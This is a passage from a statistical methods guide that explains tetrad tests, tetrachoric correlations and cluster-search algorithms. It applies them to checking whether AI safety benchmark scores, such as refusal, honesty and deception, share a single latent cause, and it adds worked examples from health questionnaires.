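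The tetrachoric correlation is meant to undo this. It assumes that each pass-or-fail score reflects a continuous, normally distributed quantity, and that a model passes when this quantity exceeds a threshold. The analyst sets each item's threshold from its pass rate, then finds the correlation between the two underlying quantities that would produce the observed number of models passing both items. Suppose half the models pass each item and a third pass both. The ordinary correlation is (1/3 − 1/4)/(1/4) = 0.33. If the underlying quantities correlate at r, the chance that both exceed their medians is 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π). This equals 1/3 when r is 0.5, so the tetrachoric correlation is 0.5. For scores with three or more ordered values, such as full refusal, partial compliance and full compliance, the polychoric correlation works the same way, with more than one threshold per item.

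These estimates become unreliable when few models fail. If 7 of 134 models fail one item and 7 fail another, and the items are unrelated, the expected number failing both is 0.37. Usually no model will fail both, and the estimated correlation then approaches −1. The estimates also assume a normal distribution, which is doubtful if models either have a trained refusal habit or don't.

*Model Fit in Structural Equation Models with Censored, Ordinal, and Dichotomous Variables* (Hipp and Bollen, 2003) extends the tetrad test, which previously required continuous scores, to scores of this kind. The extended test treats the observed categories as coarse versions of underlying continuous variables and tests the tetrads of those variables. Like the original test, it can sometimes compare two diagrams when neither is a special case of the other, which the standard likelihood-ratio test can't do.

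Ordinary correlations are sometimes good enough for tetrad tests on binary data. Wang (2020), in *Causal Clustering for 1-Factor Measurement Models on Data with Various Types*, proves that the tetrads are exactly zero if the common cause and all four indicators are binary. The same holds if the cause is continuous and only one indicator is binary, provided the other indicators depend linearly on the cause with normally distributed errors. If two indicators are binary instead, only the tetrad that leaves out the covariance between those two is guaranteed to be zero.

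If all four items are binary and the cause is continuous, the tetrads vanish only approximately. When half the models pass each item, the covariance between two items is arcsin(r)/2π, where r is their underlying correlation. Since arcsin(r) is within 10% of r for r up to 0.65, the covariances are nearly proportional to the underlying correlations and the tetrads are near zero. The approximation also works reasonably well for thresholds within one standard deviation of the mean, which correspond to pass rates between about 16% and 84%, but many safety items fall outside that range.

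Wang then simulated data with five latent variables, each with four indicators, and ran a search algorithm that uses tetrads to group the indicators. With 2,000 observations, the groups it found were mostly correct for every type of data. But when the indicators were binary with uneven pass rates, the algorithm missed many true members. The share it recovered fell from about 0.8 to below 0.4 as the latent variables became more closely connected. Performance also declined for uneven splits with tetrachoric correlations. More response categories helped, and with more than six the correlations were within 10% of those for continuous scores.

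*Permutation-Based Rank Test in the Presence of Discretization* (2025) reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that existing rank tests hardly work on discretised data. (A tetrad test, the simplest rank test, checks whether the 2×2 table of covariances between two pairs of indicators has proportional rows.) This is compatible with the earlier result, because rows that are only approximately proportional will pass the test in a small sample and fail it in a large one. The paper's alternative test, based on reshuffling the data, kept false rejections at the intended rate in simulations. For alignment data, the simplest precaution is to average enough items per scenario family that the scores are close to continuous.

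### Structure in a large leaderboard

Hardy and colleagues analysed a table of item scores with thousands of rows. Their six benchmarks test abilities rather than alignment, and cover general knowledge, graduate-level science, mathematics, instruction-following and two kinds of reasoning. The benchmarks contain more than 20,000 items, too many to analyse at once, so the team drew 400 small random samples of items and calculated tetrachoric correlations within each. They then compared six candidate structures using confirmatory factor analysis, which tests structures that the analyst specifies in advance.

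A single general factor fit poorly, reaching 0.76 on the comparative fit index, where 1 is perfect and the usual standard is 0.95. They preferred a bifactor structure, in which each item depends on a general factor and on a separate factor for its own benchmark. It reached 0.84. Letting the benchmark factors correlate raised the index to 0.89 but made predictions of held-out responses much worse. When they shuffled which benchmark each item belonged to as a control, the bifactor index fell only to about 0.80, so much of its fit did not depend on which benchmarks the items came from.

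None of the six structures accounted for all the correlations. For each pair of items, Hardy and colleagues estimated how much the fit would improve if the two error terms were allowed to correlate. Even under the best-fitting structures, they found persistent local dependence (correlation that remains after holding the latent variables fixed). All six structures also underestimated how strongly items from different benchmarks correlate.

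Suppose AI models differ in how well they follow a required answer format, z, and the scores on items i and j depend on z with strengths b_i and b_j. If an analysis omits z, the errors of the two items will have a covariance of b_i b_j times the variance of z. A tetrad containing that pair will generally differ from zero, even if one ability drives all four items.

Generalizability theory, applied to the same data, divides the variance in scores among its sources. The benchmark accounted for 43% of the variance, because some benchmarks are harder than others. The contributor (essentially the account that submitted the model) accounted for 8.6%, the architecture for 4.2% and the type of tuning for 1.9%. A separate calculation linked about 40% of the variation to model size.

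Differences in difficulty between benchmarks don't distort a tetrad test on benchmark averages, because covariances don't depend on a benchmark's mean score across models. Model size and contributor are a bigger problem because they can affect scores on several benchmarks at once. The general factor rose steadily with model size. An evaluator collecting alignment scores should therefore record each model's size, developer and release date, and check whether the correlations remain among models of similar size. Hardy and colleagues caution that the variance shares they report are not causal effects, and that the leaderboard's records are of unknown quality.

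### Unstable items and unstable answers

With fewer models, statistics for single items can be largely due to chance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each safety item's discrimination, which is how sharply the probability of a safe answer rises with a model's position on the latent variable. They split their models at random into two halves, picked the 25 most discriminating items using one half, and estimated the discrimination of those items again using the other. On average, the items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench, a similar benchmark.

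An item may happen to separate a small group of models perfectly, which makes the best-fitting curve infinitely steep. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues added priors, assumptions that pull extreme estimates back towards ordinary values, and item retention rose to 68% on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. Even so, if an evaluator picks the best-looking items and tests their structure on the same models, the result will partly reflect chance. It is better to choose items using some families of models and run the test on others.

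Answers also vary when the same item is repeated. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues sent the same items more than once to the same endpoints (the addresses through which programs reach a hosted AI model). On Do-Not-Answer, where a classifier scores the replies, an endpoint's scores differed between repeats on a median of 2.8% of items. On TruthfulQA, the median was 25%. An automatic judge there measures how similar a reply is to reference answers and applies a cut-off, so a small change in wording can change the score.

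Suppose half the models pass each item and the disagreements are spread evenly. With a disagreement rate of 25%, two runs of one item would correlate at 0.5 across models, and two items whose stable scores correlate at 0.6 would appear to correlate at 0.3. With a disagreement rate of 2.8%, the same two items would appear to correlate at 0.57.

Independent noise of this kind doesn't bias a tetrad test. Each of the two products in a tetrad contains every indicator once, so shrinking one indicator's covariances shrinks both products by the same factor, and a tetrad of zero stays at zero. The noise does make nonzero tetrads harder to detect. Errors that a judge repeats across several benchmarks are worse because they add correlation between those benchmarks' scores.

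Hosted models can also change without notice. One endpoint's answers to 33.6% of TruthfulQA items differed from those it gave two months earlier, while resampling alone would have changed only 2.0%. Collecting all of a model's scores within a few days reduces the risk that one row contains scores from two different models.

### Checks before testing

Researchers should first remove items that every model passes or every model fails. These items have zero covariance with everything else, so any tetrad that includes one is also zero, and a set of useless items would pass the test perfectly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues began with 5,255 items and had 5,067 left after removing those with no valid answers or no variation. Items that nearly every model passes cause almost the same problem. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* finds that a substantial share of the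 questions in MMLU-Pro, which was meant to be hard, are now very easy for 72 models released after June 2024.

The next check is whether all the scores run in the same direction. Reversing a whole indicator changes the sign of both products in a tetrad, so a tetrad difference of zero stays zero. Averaging items scored in opposite directions is an error, because the items partly cancel. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked at two benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests and one that rewards answering harmless ones. The average correlation among the three was −0.18 with the published scoring and 0.78 after they reversed the third. Correlating each item with the total of all the other items helps find problems with single items. A clearly negative correlation often means a wrong answer key or a reversed score, though the item may also measure something different from the rest.

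Missing scores can change which models are in the sample. Of the 192 models in the safety data, 169 had responses on all eight benchmarks, but only 134 had a valid score on every retained item, because the automatic judges failed on at least one reply from each of the other 35. If judges fail most often on strange or garbled replies, the excluded models are not a random selection. Instead of excluding models, the evaluator could calculate each covariance from all the models that have both scores. But the covariances in a tetrad would then come from different sets of models, and the tetrad could differ from zero for that reason alone. Running the test both ways shows whether the missing scores affect the result.

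Other researchers can repeat these checks only if the evaluator publishes every model's score on every item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues for making this standard practice and presents OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 AI models to over 160,000 items. Each dataset covers between 11 and 252 models, and 11 is far too few for a tetrad test. The main objection to publishing is that test items may leak into training data, so the paper suggests delaying release or giving access to verified researchers. A table of scores with a code for each item and its scenario family would be enough to test structure, and the prompts could stay private.

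## The tetrad test, step by step

If one latent variable causes several indicators, their covariances follow a pattern that doesn't depend on how strongly the variable affects each indicator. The tetrad test checks for this pattern in four indicators at a time. It requires only their six covariances, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate the latent variable or its loadings.

### Where the constraint comes from

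Write φ for the variance of η. In a reflective model with unrelated errors, the covariance of indicators i and j is

σ_ij = λ_i λ_j φ

The six covariances form three pairs in which each indicator appears exactly once. Multiplying the two members of each pair gives the same result:

σ12 σ34 = σ13 σ24 = σ14 σ23 = λ1 λ2 λ3 λ4 φ²

Each product contains every loading once, so the products are equal whatever the loadings are. The three tetrads are the differences between them:

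τ1234 = σ12 σ34 − σ13 σ24

τ1342 = σ13 σ24 − σ14 σ23

τ1423 = σ14 σ23 − σ12 σ34

A single common cause requires all three tetrad differences to vanish, meaning they equal zero in the population. The three always add up to zero, so if two vanish, the third does too. Correlations can replace covariances because dividing by the standard deviations scales all three products by the same factor.

Charles Spearman used this constraint in the early twentieth century to argue that marks in Classics, French, English and mathematics all depend on one general intelligence. John Wishart published a significance test for normally distributed scores in 1928, and Bollen extended it in 1990 to other distributions and to several tetrads at once (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable*).

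Clark Glymour and colleagues proposed using the constraint to search for a diagram whose tetrads match the data, as Ryoo and Hwang (2017) recount in *Model Evaluation in Generalized Structured Component Analysis Using Confirmatory Tetrad Analysis*. In 1993, Bollen and Kwok-Fai Ting proposed the reverse order, confirmatory tetrad analysis, in which the analyst draws the diagram first and then tests the tetrads it implies. In *A Tetrad Test for Causal Indicators*, Bollen and Ting (2000) applied this method to choosing between reflective and causal-formative indicators, and stressed that it tests theories rather than generating them.

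### A shared judge

Suppose a deception benchmark has four scenario families, and one disposition drives them with invented loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The correlations are then r12 = 0.56, r13 = 0.48, r14 = 0.40, r23 = 0.42, r24 = 0.35 and r34 = 0.30. The three products are 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42. Each equals 0.168, so all the tetrads are zero.

Now suppose the same automatic judge grades families 3 and 4, and gives scores that are too high to AI models that write in a certain style. This raises r34 by 0.20 to 0.50. The first product becomes 0.56 × 0.50 = 0.28, and the other two stay at 0.168. Two tetrads are now 0.112 and −0.112, and the third is still zero.

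Only τ1342 still vanishes, and it is the only tetrad that doesn't include r12 or r34. The extra correlation must therefore be between families 1 and 2 or between families 3 and 4, but the tetrads can't show which. To tell, the evaluator would have to know that families 3 and 4 share a judge.

In a real sample, no tetrad is exactly zero, so the evaluator needs a standard error. Drton, Sturmfels and Sullivant (2008), in *Algebraic Factor Analysis*, give Wishart's formula. For τ1234, with standardised scores from N AI models, it is

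SE² = (N + 1)/((N − 1)(N − 2)) × (1 − r14²)(1 − r23²) − D/(N − 2)

This version applies when the true tetrad is zero, as the test assumes. D is the determinant of the table of correlations, which is 1 when the indicators are uncorrelated and approaches 0 as they become redundant. Here D is 0.359 and (1 − r14²)(1 − r23²) is 0.692. The safety data of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues has complete scores for 134 AI models. With that many models, the standard error is 0.051, so the tetrad of 0.112 is about 2.2 standard errors from zero. With 24 models, the standard error is 0.134 and the tetrad is about 0.8 standard errors from zero.

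The usual 5% test requires the observed tetrad to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Because the observed tetrad varies around 0.112 from sample to sample, an evaluator with 134 AI models has only slightly better than an even chance of detecting the judge. With 24 models, the chance is about 13%. An 80% chance would take roughly 210 independent models. Model families lower the chance of detection. If they reduce the information in 134 models to that in 67 independent ones, as in an earlier example, a tetrad of 0.112 is about 1.5 standard errors from zero.

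A judge effect that adds 0.20 to one correlation is fairly serious, since 0.20 is two-thirds of the correlation that the disposition itself produces between families 3 and 4. With the sample sizes now available for safety benchmarks, the tetrad test could easily fail to detect it.

### More than four indicators

Five indicators contain five different foursomes and therefore 15 tetrads. Many of these are redundant, because the vanishing of some guarantees the vanishing of others. To count the independent ones, set φ to 1. The p indicators have p(p − 1)/2 covariances, and a single common cause has to reproduce them all with p loadings. The number of independent constraints is the difference:

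p(p − 1)/2 − p = p(p − 3)/2

This gives 2 tetrads for four indicators, 5 for five, and 629 of the 198,135 tetrads for 37. Drton and colleagues note that five tetrads are enough for five indicators only if none of the covariances is zero. Otherwise, the chosen five can all vanish while one of the rest does not.

To test all the implied tetrads together, the analyst puts an independent set of them in a list t and computes

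T = N × t′ V⁻¹ t

V is N times the estimated covariance matrix of the sample tetrads. In effect, T divides each tetrad by its sampling error, squares the results and adds them up, adjusting for correlations between them. If the diagram is right and the sample is large, T follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are independent tetrads.

In the shared-judge example with 134 AI models, T is about 5.2 with two degrees of freedom (p = 0.07), so the joint test does not quite reject a single cause. Testing τ1234 alone gave a clearer result because that choice relied on the evaluator already suspecting the right pair. With 24 AI models, T is 0.9 (p = 0.63).

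The analyst can choose the independent set in several ways, and T changes slightly with the choice. Bauldry and Bollen (2015) repeat a test with five randomly chosen sets in *tetrad*, which presents commands for the statistics program Stata. The chi-square ranges from 6.49 to 6.59 and the p-value from 0.25 to 0.26, so the choice hardly matters there. Hipp, Bauer and Bollen (2005) describe similar software for SAS in *Conducting Tetrad Tests of Model Fit and Contrasts of Tetrad-Nested Models*.

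Sample size matters much more. *Bootstrapping a Test Statistic for Vanishing Tetrads* (Bollen and Ting, 1998) found in simulations that T departs further from the chi-square distribution as the sample shrinks and the number of tetrads grows. The paper recommends a bootstrap for small and moderate samples. The analyst transforms the scores so that the diagram fits them exactly, then draws many new samples with replacement from the transformed table and computes T in each. The p-value is the share of these samples with a T at least as large as the T from the real data. For AI models, drawing whole families at a time would be sensible.

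With 37 benchmarks and 134 AI models, the joint test cannot be computed if the analyst estimates V directly from the scores. The list has 629 tetrads but the table has only 134 rows, so V has no inverse. One modified statistic, which Ryoo and Hwang credit to Johnson and Bodner, uses only the variance of each tetrad and ignores the overlap between tetrads, so it needs no inverse and no search for redundant tetrads. For very long lists, *Testing Many Constraints in Possibly Irregular Models Using Incomplete U-Statistics* (2022) tests 2,730 tetrads from 15 variables at once by averaging small calculations over randomly chosen groups of observations.

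A simpler approach is to test the tetrads one by one and correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by that number, so with five tetrads and a level of 0.05, rejecting any one of them requires p < 0.01. *Detecting Causal Relations Among Indicators with the CTA Test* (Cefis, Angelelli and colleagues, 2025) found in simulations that this was too conservative, especially with small samples and many indicators. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false rejections among all rejections, detected more of the tetrads that really differed from zero.

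Using fewer indicators is probably better for an alignment benchmark. Six scenario families give nine independent tetrads, and data from 134 AI models are enough to test these reasonably well.

### Which tetrads each diagram implies

A diagram with causal-formative indicators implies fewer vanishing tetrads than one in which every indicator is reflective. Take three reflective indicators and a fourth variable that is connected to them only through η. Call its covariance with η c. Its covariance with indicator i is then λ_i c, and all three products are again equal:

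σ12 σ34 = σ13 σ24 = σ14 σ23 = λ1 λ2 λ3 φ c

This derivation doesn't depend on why the fourth variable covaries with η. All three tetrads vanish whether it is another effect of η, a cause of η, or an effect of a different latent variable that correlates with η. *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (2012) gives the last case as a standard result, which holds however the two latent variables are related.

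With two reflective indicators (1 and 2) and two causes (3 and 4), only one tetrad has to vanish. The covariances between the indicators and the causes are λ1 c3, λ1 c4, λ2 c3 and λ2 c4, so σ13 σ24 = σ14 σ23. But the two causes can correlate to any degree, so σ12 σ34 need not equal the other two products. If three or all four of the variables are causes, no tetrad has to vanish.

An analyst can use these rules to count the implied tetrads, or let software do it. Bauldry and Bollen's method is to fit the diagram, compute every tetrad from the covariances the fitted diagram predicts, and keep those that are zero.

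If the five alignment scores have a single common cause, all 15 tetrads vanish. The MIMIC model, in which three trained behaviours (refusal, over-refusal and sycophancy) cause a willingness to cooperate with oversight, implies only three vanishing tetrads. They vanish when the ratio of a behaviour's covariance with the deception score to its covariance with the shutdown score is the same for all three trained behaviours. Franke and colleagues' proportionality test for formative indicators is based on the same idea. A composite of the five scores implies no vanishing tetrads.

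All three tetrads that the MIMIC model implies are among the 15 that the single common cause implies. Bollen and Ting call such models tetrad-nested. The analyst can compare the difference between the two models' chi-squares with a chi-square distribution whose degrees of freedom are the difference in the number of independent tetrads. A significant difference favours the model with fewer implied tetrads, because the extra tetrads of the stricter model don't vanish. Otherwise, the analyst has no reason to give up the stricter model.

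Bauldry and Bollen demonstrate the comparison on 500 simulated observations of five indicators, all caused by one latent variable. The correct diagram has five independent tetrads and a chi-square of 6.49 (p = 0.26). A wrong diagram, which treats two of the indicators as causes, has four independent tetrads and a chi-square of 6.45 (p = 0.17). Both diagrams pass, and the difference of 0.04 with one degree of freedom (p = 0.84) gives no reason to prefer the wrong diagram. But the comparison doesn't rule out that diagram, because everything it implies is true of these data.

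A diagram can also include a shared source of error, such as the judge in the earlier example. Bauldry and Bollen do this with three blood pressure readings, each with a systolic and a diastolic value. In their diagram, the six values reflect a person's two underlying pressures, but something about each reading, such as a badly fitted cuff, also affects both of its values. The diagram still implies enough vanishing tetrads for a test with six degrees of freedom, which it passed easily (p = 0.95). An evaluator who knows which benchmarks share a judge could add that judge to the diagram and test the remaining tetrads.

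### The EQ-5D study

Health researchers have used confirmatory tetrad analysis to sort questionnaire items into causes and effects. Bollen, Lennox and Dahly (2009) wrote a guide for them, *Practical Application of the Vanishing Tetrad Test for Causal Indicator Measurement Models*. It uses items from a quality-of-life questionnaire that seem more likely to be causes than effects.

*Exploring the causal and effect nature of EQ-5D dimensions* (Gamst-Klaussen, Gudex and Olsen, 2018) applied the method to the EQ-5D, a questionnaire that health economists use to compare the benefits of treatments. Respondents rate their problems on a five-level scale in five areas: mobility, self-care (washing and dressing), usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The data came from a 2012 online survey of 7,933 people in six countries, of whom 6,173 had a chronic disease and 1,760 were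 healthy.

The researchers expected pain and anxiety to lower people's quality of life, and the effects to appear in what people can do. They were less sure about mobility, because pain makes walking difficult, and difficulty walking interferes with washing and working. They therefore tested three diagrams with tetrad tests and fitted each one by confirmatory factor analysis.

| Effects of quality of life | Causes of quality of life | Vanishing tetrads | Independent tetrads | Chi-square | Comparative fit index | RMSEA |
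|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | None | 15 | 5 | 1,500.00 | 0.967 | 0.117 |
| Mobility, self-care, usual activities | Pain, anxiety | 9 | 4 | 893.79 | 0.969 | 0.122 |
| Self-care, usual activities | Pain, anxiety, mobility | 3 | 2 | 105.84 | 0.992 | 0.075 |

The tetrad test rejected all three diagrams (p < 0.0001). The study lists 15, 6 and 3 degrees of freedom, which don't match the numbers of independent tetrads, but the chi-squares are so large that the test rejects the diagrams with either count. In the nested comparison, the diagram with three causes was clearly better than the one with two (a difference of 787.62, p < 0.0001). Only the diagram with three causes had an adequate RMSEA, a measure of misfit that should be no higher than about 0.08. Gamst-Klaussen and colleagues concluded that pain, anxiety and mobility are mostly causes, while self-care and usual activities are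 effects.

The all-effects diagram scored 0.967 on the comparative fit index, above the usual standard of 0.95. An analyst who looked only at that index would have accepted all five indicators as reflective.

The published rank correlations show roughly where the diagrams fail. Number mobility, self-care, usual activities and pain from 1 to 4. The three products are

r12 r34 = 0.57 × 0.62 = 0.353

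r13 r24 = 0.73 × 0.42 = 0.307

r14 r23 = 0.63 × 0.59 = 0.372

so the tetrads are 0.047, −0.065 and 0.018. The all-effects diagram requires all three to vanish. So does the diagram with two causes, because this foursome then consists of three effects and one cause. The diagram with three causes requires only the first to vanish, and 0.047 is still more than eight standard errors from zero by Wishart's formula.

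Gamst-Klaussen and colleagues comment that significant chi-squares are usual in large samples, which is true, but here the misfit has a pattern. If pain, anxiety and mobility affect self-care and usual activities only through quality of life, the ratio of a cause's correlation with self-care to its correlation with usual activities should be the same for all three. It is 0.42/0.62 = 0.68 for pain and 0.27/0.40 = 0.68 for anxiety, but 0.57/0.73 = 0.78 for mobility. People who have trouble walking have more trouble washing and dressing than the diagram implies. The obvious explanation is that difficulty moving makes washing and dressing harder directly, whatever the person's general quality of life.

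The study also offers evidence about which problems come first. Of the 6,403 respondents who were not in full health, 47% reported pain or anxiety without any problem with mobility, self-care or usual activities, while only 1.5% reported the reverse. This fits the idea that symptoms precede loss of function. It would also fit a single reflective trait if people tick "slight pain" at a much milder level of ill health than "slight problems washing". Such differences in thresholds can also distort the tetrads, as with easy and hard pass-or-fail items. This is a risk here because about 57% of the whole sample reported no problem in any of the three functional areas. The survey measured everybody once, so it cannot show whether pain came before the loss of function.

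### What a rejection means

If the implied tetrads clearly don't vanish, at least one assumption of the diagram is wrong, but the indicators need not be formative. In the shared-judge example, one disposition drives all four scenario families, yet the test can reject the diagram. Two correlated dispositions would also produce a rejection. Some researchers nevertheless treat a single nonvanishing tetrad as evidence of a formative construct, a rule built into a popular version of the test. Cefis and colleagues describe this rule and add that the choice between a formative and a reflective model should rest mainly on theory.

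Curved relationships can cause false rejections too. Ying and colleagues simulated four indicators with a single common cause and made two of them also depend on the square of that cause. With slight curvature, the standard test at the 5% level rejected the true diagram in 8.5% of samples of 500 and 15.5% of samples of 1,000. With stronger curvature, the rejection rates were 85% and 99.5%. Rejections rose with sample size because the curvature makes the true values of the tetrads differ from zero.

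Their alternative test allows for curvature. It estimates transformations of indicators 3 and 4 that should each respond to the latent variable in the same way as indicator 2. If the indicators are related only through one common cause, indicator 2 and the two transformed indicators have the same average at every level of indicator 1. The most flexible version of the test wrongly rejected the true diagram in fewer than 1% of samples. But when the researchers removed the curvature and added a weak direct link between two indicators, it detected the link in 45% of samples of size 500, compared with 73% for the standard test.

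This matters for alignment scores because success on some items rises and then falls as a propensity such as caution increases. An evaluator who gets a rejection should plot the indicators against one another before inferring several dispositions.

In a very large sample, the test may reject a diagram over a discrepancy too small to matter. Ryoo and Hwang had social skills ratings for 18,174 children, considered the sample too large for a useful test of a single diagram, and relied on comparing diagrams. The size of a tetrad is still informative in such a sample. In the EQ-5D data, the tetrad of −0.065 is the difference between products of 0.307 and 0.372, and an analyst can judge whether that difference is important. It is about 11 standard errors from zero with 7,933 people, while a tetrad of the same size would be about 1.5 standard errors from zero with 134.

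### What a pass means

Passing the test is stronger evidence when the test could have detected smaller violations. Suppose the correlations in the deception example exactly match what the single disposition implies, so the observed tetrad is zero. With 134 AI models, the 95% interval for the true tetrad is about ±0.09, which is compatible with a judge that adds 0.16 to r34. With 24 AI models, the interval is about ±0.24, which is compatible with a judge that adds more than 0.4. Reporting this interval is more useful than reporting that the test passed.

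Weak correlations make passing the tetrad test even less informative. If the loadings in the example were all 0.3, each correlation would be 0.09. The same judge would raise r34 to 0.29, but the tetrad would be only 0.09 × 0.29 − 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.018. That is about 0.6 standard errors with 134 AI models, and reaching 2.2 standard errors would take more than 1,400 models. Every tetrad is also zero if one indicator, such as an item that every model passes, is unrelated to the other three. Cefis and colleagues therefore recommend first checking that the indicators correlate.

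The p-value is also unreliable in this situation. Changing one covariance changes the tetrad in proportion to the covariance it is multiplied by. If all four covariances are close to zero, small errors in them hardly change the tetrad, and the usual approximation to its sampling distribution fails. *Wald tests of singular hypotheses* (2013) shows that the squared, standardised tetrad follows the chi-square distribution in large samples if at least one of the four covariances is nonzero, but follows a different distribution if all four are zero. *Algebraic tests of general Gaussian latent tree models* (2018) adds that the normal approximation is already poor when correlations are weak, and that the variances of many tetrads are hard to estimate reliably even when correlations are stronger.

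Even a strong pass doesn't distinguish a fourth reflective indicator from a variable that only correlates with the trait. Suppose an evaluator has three scenario families that measure honesty, adds a score for resistance to shutdown, and finds that all three tetrads vanish. Resistance to shutdown may reflect honesty, or it may reflect a separate disposition that correlates with honesty, because the tetrads would vanish in both cases.

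A second shutdown score would help the evaluator tell whether the shutdown scores reflect honesty or a separate disposition. A foursome of two honesty scores and two shutdown scores has three vanishing tetrads if all four reflect honesty, but only one if the shutdown scores reflect a separate disposition. With loadings of 0.7 and a correlation of 0.3 between the dispositions, the product of the within-pair correlations is 0.240 and each product of cross-pair correlations is 0.022. With 134 AI models, that difference is about 3.9 standard errors, so the evaluator would very probably detect it. With 24, it is only about 1.5 standard errors. If the dispositions correlate at 0.9, the difference is about one standard error even with 134 AI models, and the evaluator would usually mistake the two dispositions for one.

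The tetrad test also can't detect some direct links between indicators. Ying and colleagues give an example in which one indicator's effect on another increases with the latent variable but averages out to zero, and all the tetrads still vanish. Similarly, flattery might make lying more likely in dishonest AI models and less likely in honest ones.

Ying and colleagues also report a pass for honesty in humans. In the World Values Survey, 3,997 people in Canada rated how justifiable it is to claim benefits one isn't entitled to, avoid a fare, cheat on taxes and accept a bribe, each on a scale from 1 to 10. After adjusting for gender, age, education and income, the standard test gave p = 0.787, and three versions of the alternative test gave p-values between 0.235 and 0.281. The sample is large enough to make this real evidence of a single common cause, which the researchers interpret as honesty.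 However, a general reluctance to admit that anything dishonest is justifiable could produce the same tetrads, and the survey measured opinions about cheating rather than actual cheating.

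## Searching for groups of items with one common cause

A tetrad test needs a diagram, but an evaluator with dozens of scenario families may not know which of them share a cause, or may have drawn a diagram that failed, as all three diagrams of the EQ-5D did. A common repair is to add or delete one arrow at a time until the diagram fits. *Learning the Structure of Linear Latent Variable Models* (Silva, Scheines and colleagues, 2006) reports that in simulations such repairs did little better than chance when some indicators had several causes or influenced one another. A search algorithm instead uses the tetrads of all the indicators to look for pure clusters, which are sets of indicators that share one latent cause and have no other link to each other or to the remaining indicators. The clusters it finds are hypotheses that the evaluator still has to test on other data.

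### FindOneFactorClusters

Kummerfeld and Ramsey (2016), in *Causal clustering for 1 factor measurement models*, present the FindOneFactorClusters (FOFC) algorithm. They describe it as faster than its competitors and more reliable in small samples. The user doesn't have to specify the number of latent variables.

As Wang explains, FOFC begins by looking for pure triples. It takes three indicators, adds each other indicator in turn as a fourth, and tests the tetrads of each set of four. The triple is pure if all the tetrads vanish with every fourth indicator. This works because three effects of one latent variable have vanishing tetrads with any fourth variable connected to them only through that latent variable.

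FOFC then merges overlapping pure triples. If four indicators have the same single cause, all four triples among them are pure and merge into one cluster. Finally, the algorithm outputs the largest cluster, deletes every other cluster that shares an indicator with it, and repeats this with the remaining clusters. It leaves out any indicator that ends up in no cluster.

### An example with seven indicators

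Suppose an evaluator has seven indicators, each an average over many prompts. Three measure how often an AI model refuses requests for weapons, drugs and malware. Three measure its honesty about statistics, well-known facts and its own mistakes. The seventh, how often the model declines to forge a medical certificate, depends on both caution and honesty.

Let caution and honesty correlate at 0.3. The first six indicators have loadings of 0.7, and the certificate score has a loading of 0.5 on each latent variable. Two refusal scores then correlate at 0.49, as do two honesty scores. A refusal score and an honesty score correlate at 0.147, and the certificate score correlates with each of the others at 0.455. Seven indicators give 35 foursomes, which are of five kinds:

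| Foursome | Number | The three products | Do all tetrads vanish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three refusal scores and any other | 4 | All 0.072, or all 0.223 with the certificate score | Yes |
| Three honesty scores and any other | 4 | All 0.072, or all 0.223 with the certificate score | Yes |
| Two refusal, two honesty | 9 | 0.240, 0.022, 0.022 | No |
| Two refusal, one honesty, certificate | 9 | 0.223, 0.067, 0.067 | No |
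| One refusal, two honesty, certificate | 9 | 0.223, 0.067, 0.067 | No |

Only two of the 35 triples are pure: the three refusal scores and the three honesty scores. A triple of two refusal scores and the certificate score passes with the remaining refusal score as the fourth indicator, but fails with an honesty score. The certificate score is in no pure triple, so FOFC leaves it out.

If the honesty scores had been missing from the data, FOFC would have kept the certificate score, because all the tetrads among it and the three refusal scores vanish. The certificate score would then have looked like a fourth measure of caution. Whether an indicator counts as pure therefore depends on which others are in the data, and including indicators of neighbouring traits makes the search stricter.

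Sample size also affects the result, because the search treats a tetrad as zero unless a test rejects it. By Wishart's formula, the difference between 0.223 and 0.067 is about 3.0 standard errors with 134 independent AI models, but only 1.1 with 24. With 24 models, FOFC would often accept triples that contain the certificate score and might put all seven indicators in one cluster.

An indicator that the search rejects may still belong in the evaluation. For example, forging medical certificates is harmful regardless of which disposition keeps a model from doing it, so the evaluator can report the score for that indicator separately.

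### BuildPureClusters and impure indicators

BuildPureClusters, the algorithm of Silva and colleagues, works in the opposite direction. It starts by linking every pair of indicators, and deletes a link when the tetrads show that the two indicators cannot share a cause. Silva and Scheines (2005), in *Generalized Measurement Models*, give the main rule, which uses six indicators X1, X2, X3, Y1, Y2 and Y3. X1 and Y1 have no common cause if

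- all the tetrads among X1, X2, X3 and Y1 vanish,
- all the tetrads among X1, Y1, Y2 and Y3 vanish, and
- the covariance of X1 and X2 times that of Y1 and Y2 differs from the covariance of X1 and Y2 times that of X2 and Y1.

If X1 and Y1 shared a cause, that cause would have to account for both groups of four, and the two products in the last condition would be equal.

In the example, the X's are the refusal scores and the Y's are the honesty scores. The products are 0.240 and 0.022, so the algorithm deletes every link between a refusal score and an honesty score. It keeps the certificate score's links to both kinds of score. This leaves two overlapping sets of four scores, and the algorithm gives each set a latent variable. It then removes any indicator with two latent causes, so the certificate score is removed here too. The version in the Tetrad manual's *BPC* chapter also removes any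 cluster with fewer than three indicators.

Silva and Scheines prove that if every tetrad decision is correct, indicators in different clusters have no common direct cause. But even then, indicators in the same cluster may have separate causes that tetrad tests cannot distinguish.

*Measuring Latent Causal Structure* (Silva, 2018) extends the method to keep some impure indicators. One result covers the pattern in the table, with three pure indicators for each latent variable and one in between. When those eight foursomes pass and the others fail, the indicator in between must be connected to both latent variables, so the method keeps it and draws both arrows. But with only two honesty scores, the method could not detect honesty as a separate latent variable.

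Two indicators from different clusters can share an extra source of error, for example when the same automatic judge assigns both a refusal score and an honesty score. BuildPureClusters has to remove at least one of the two, whereas Silva's method keeps both and joins them with a double-headed arrow.

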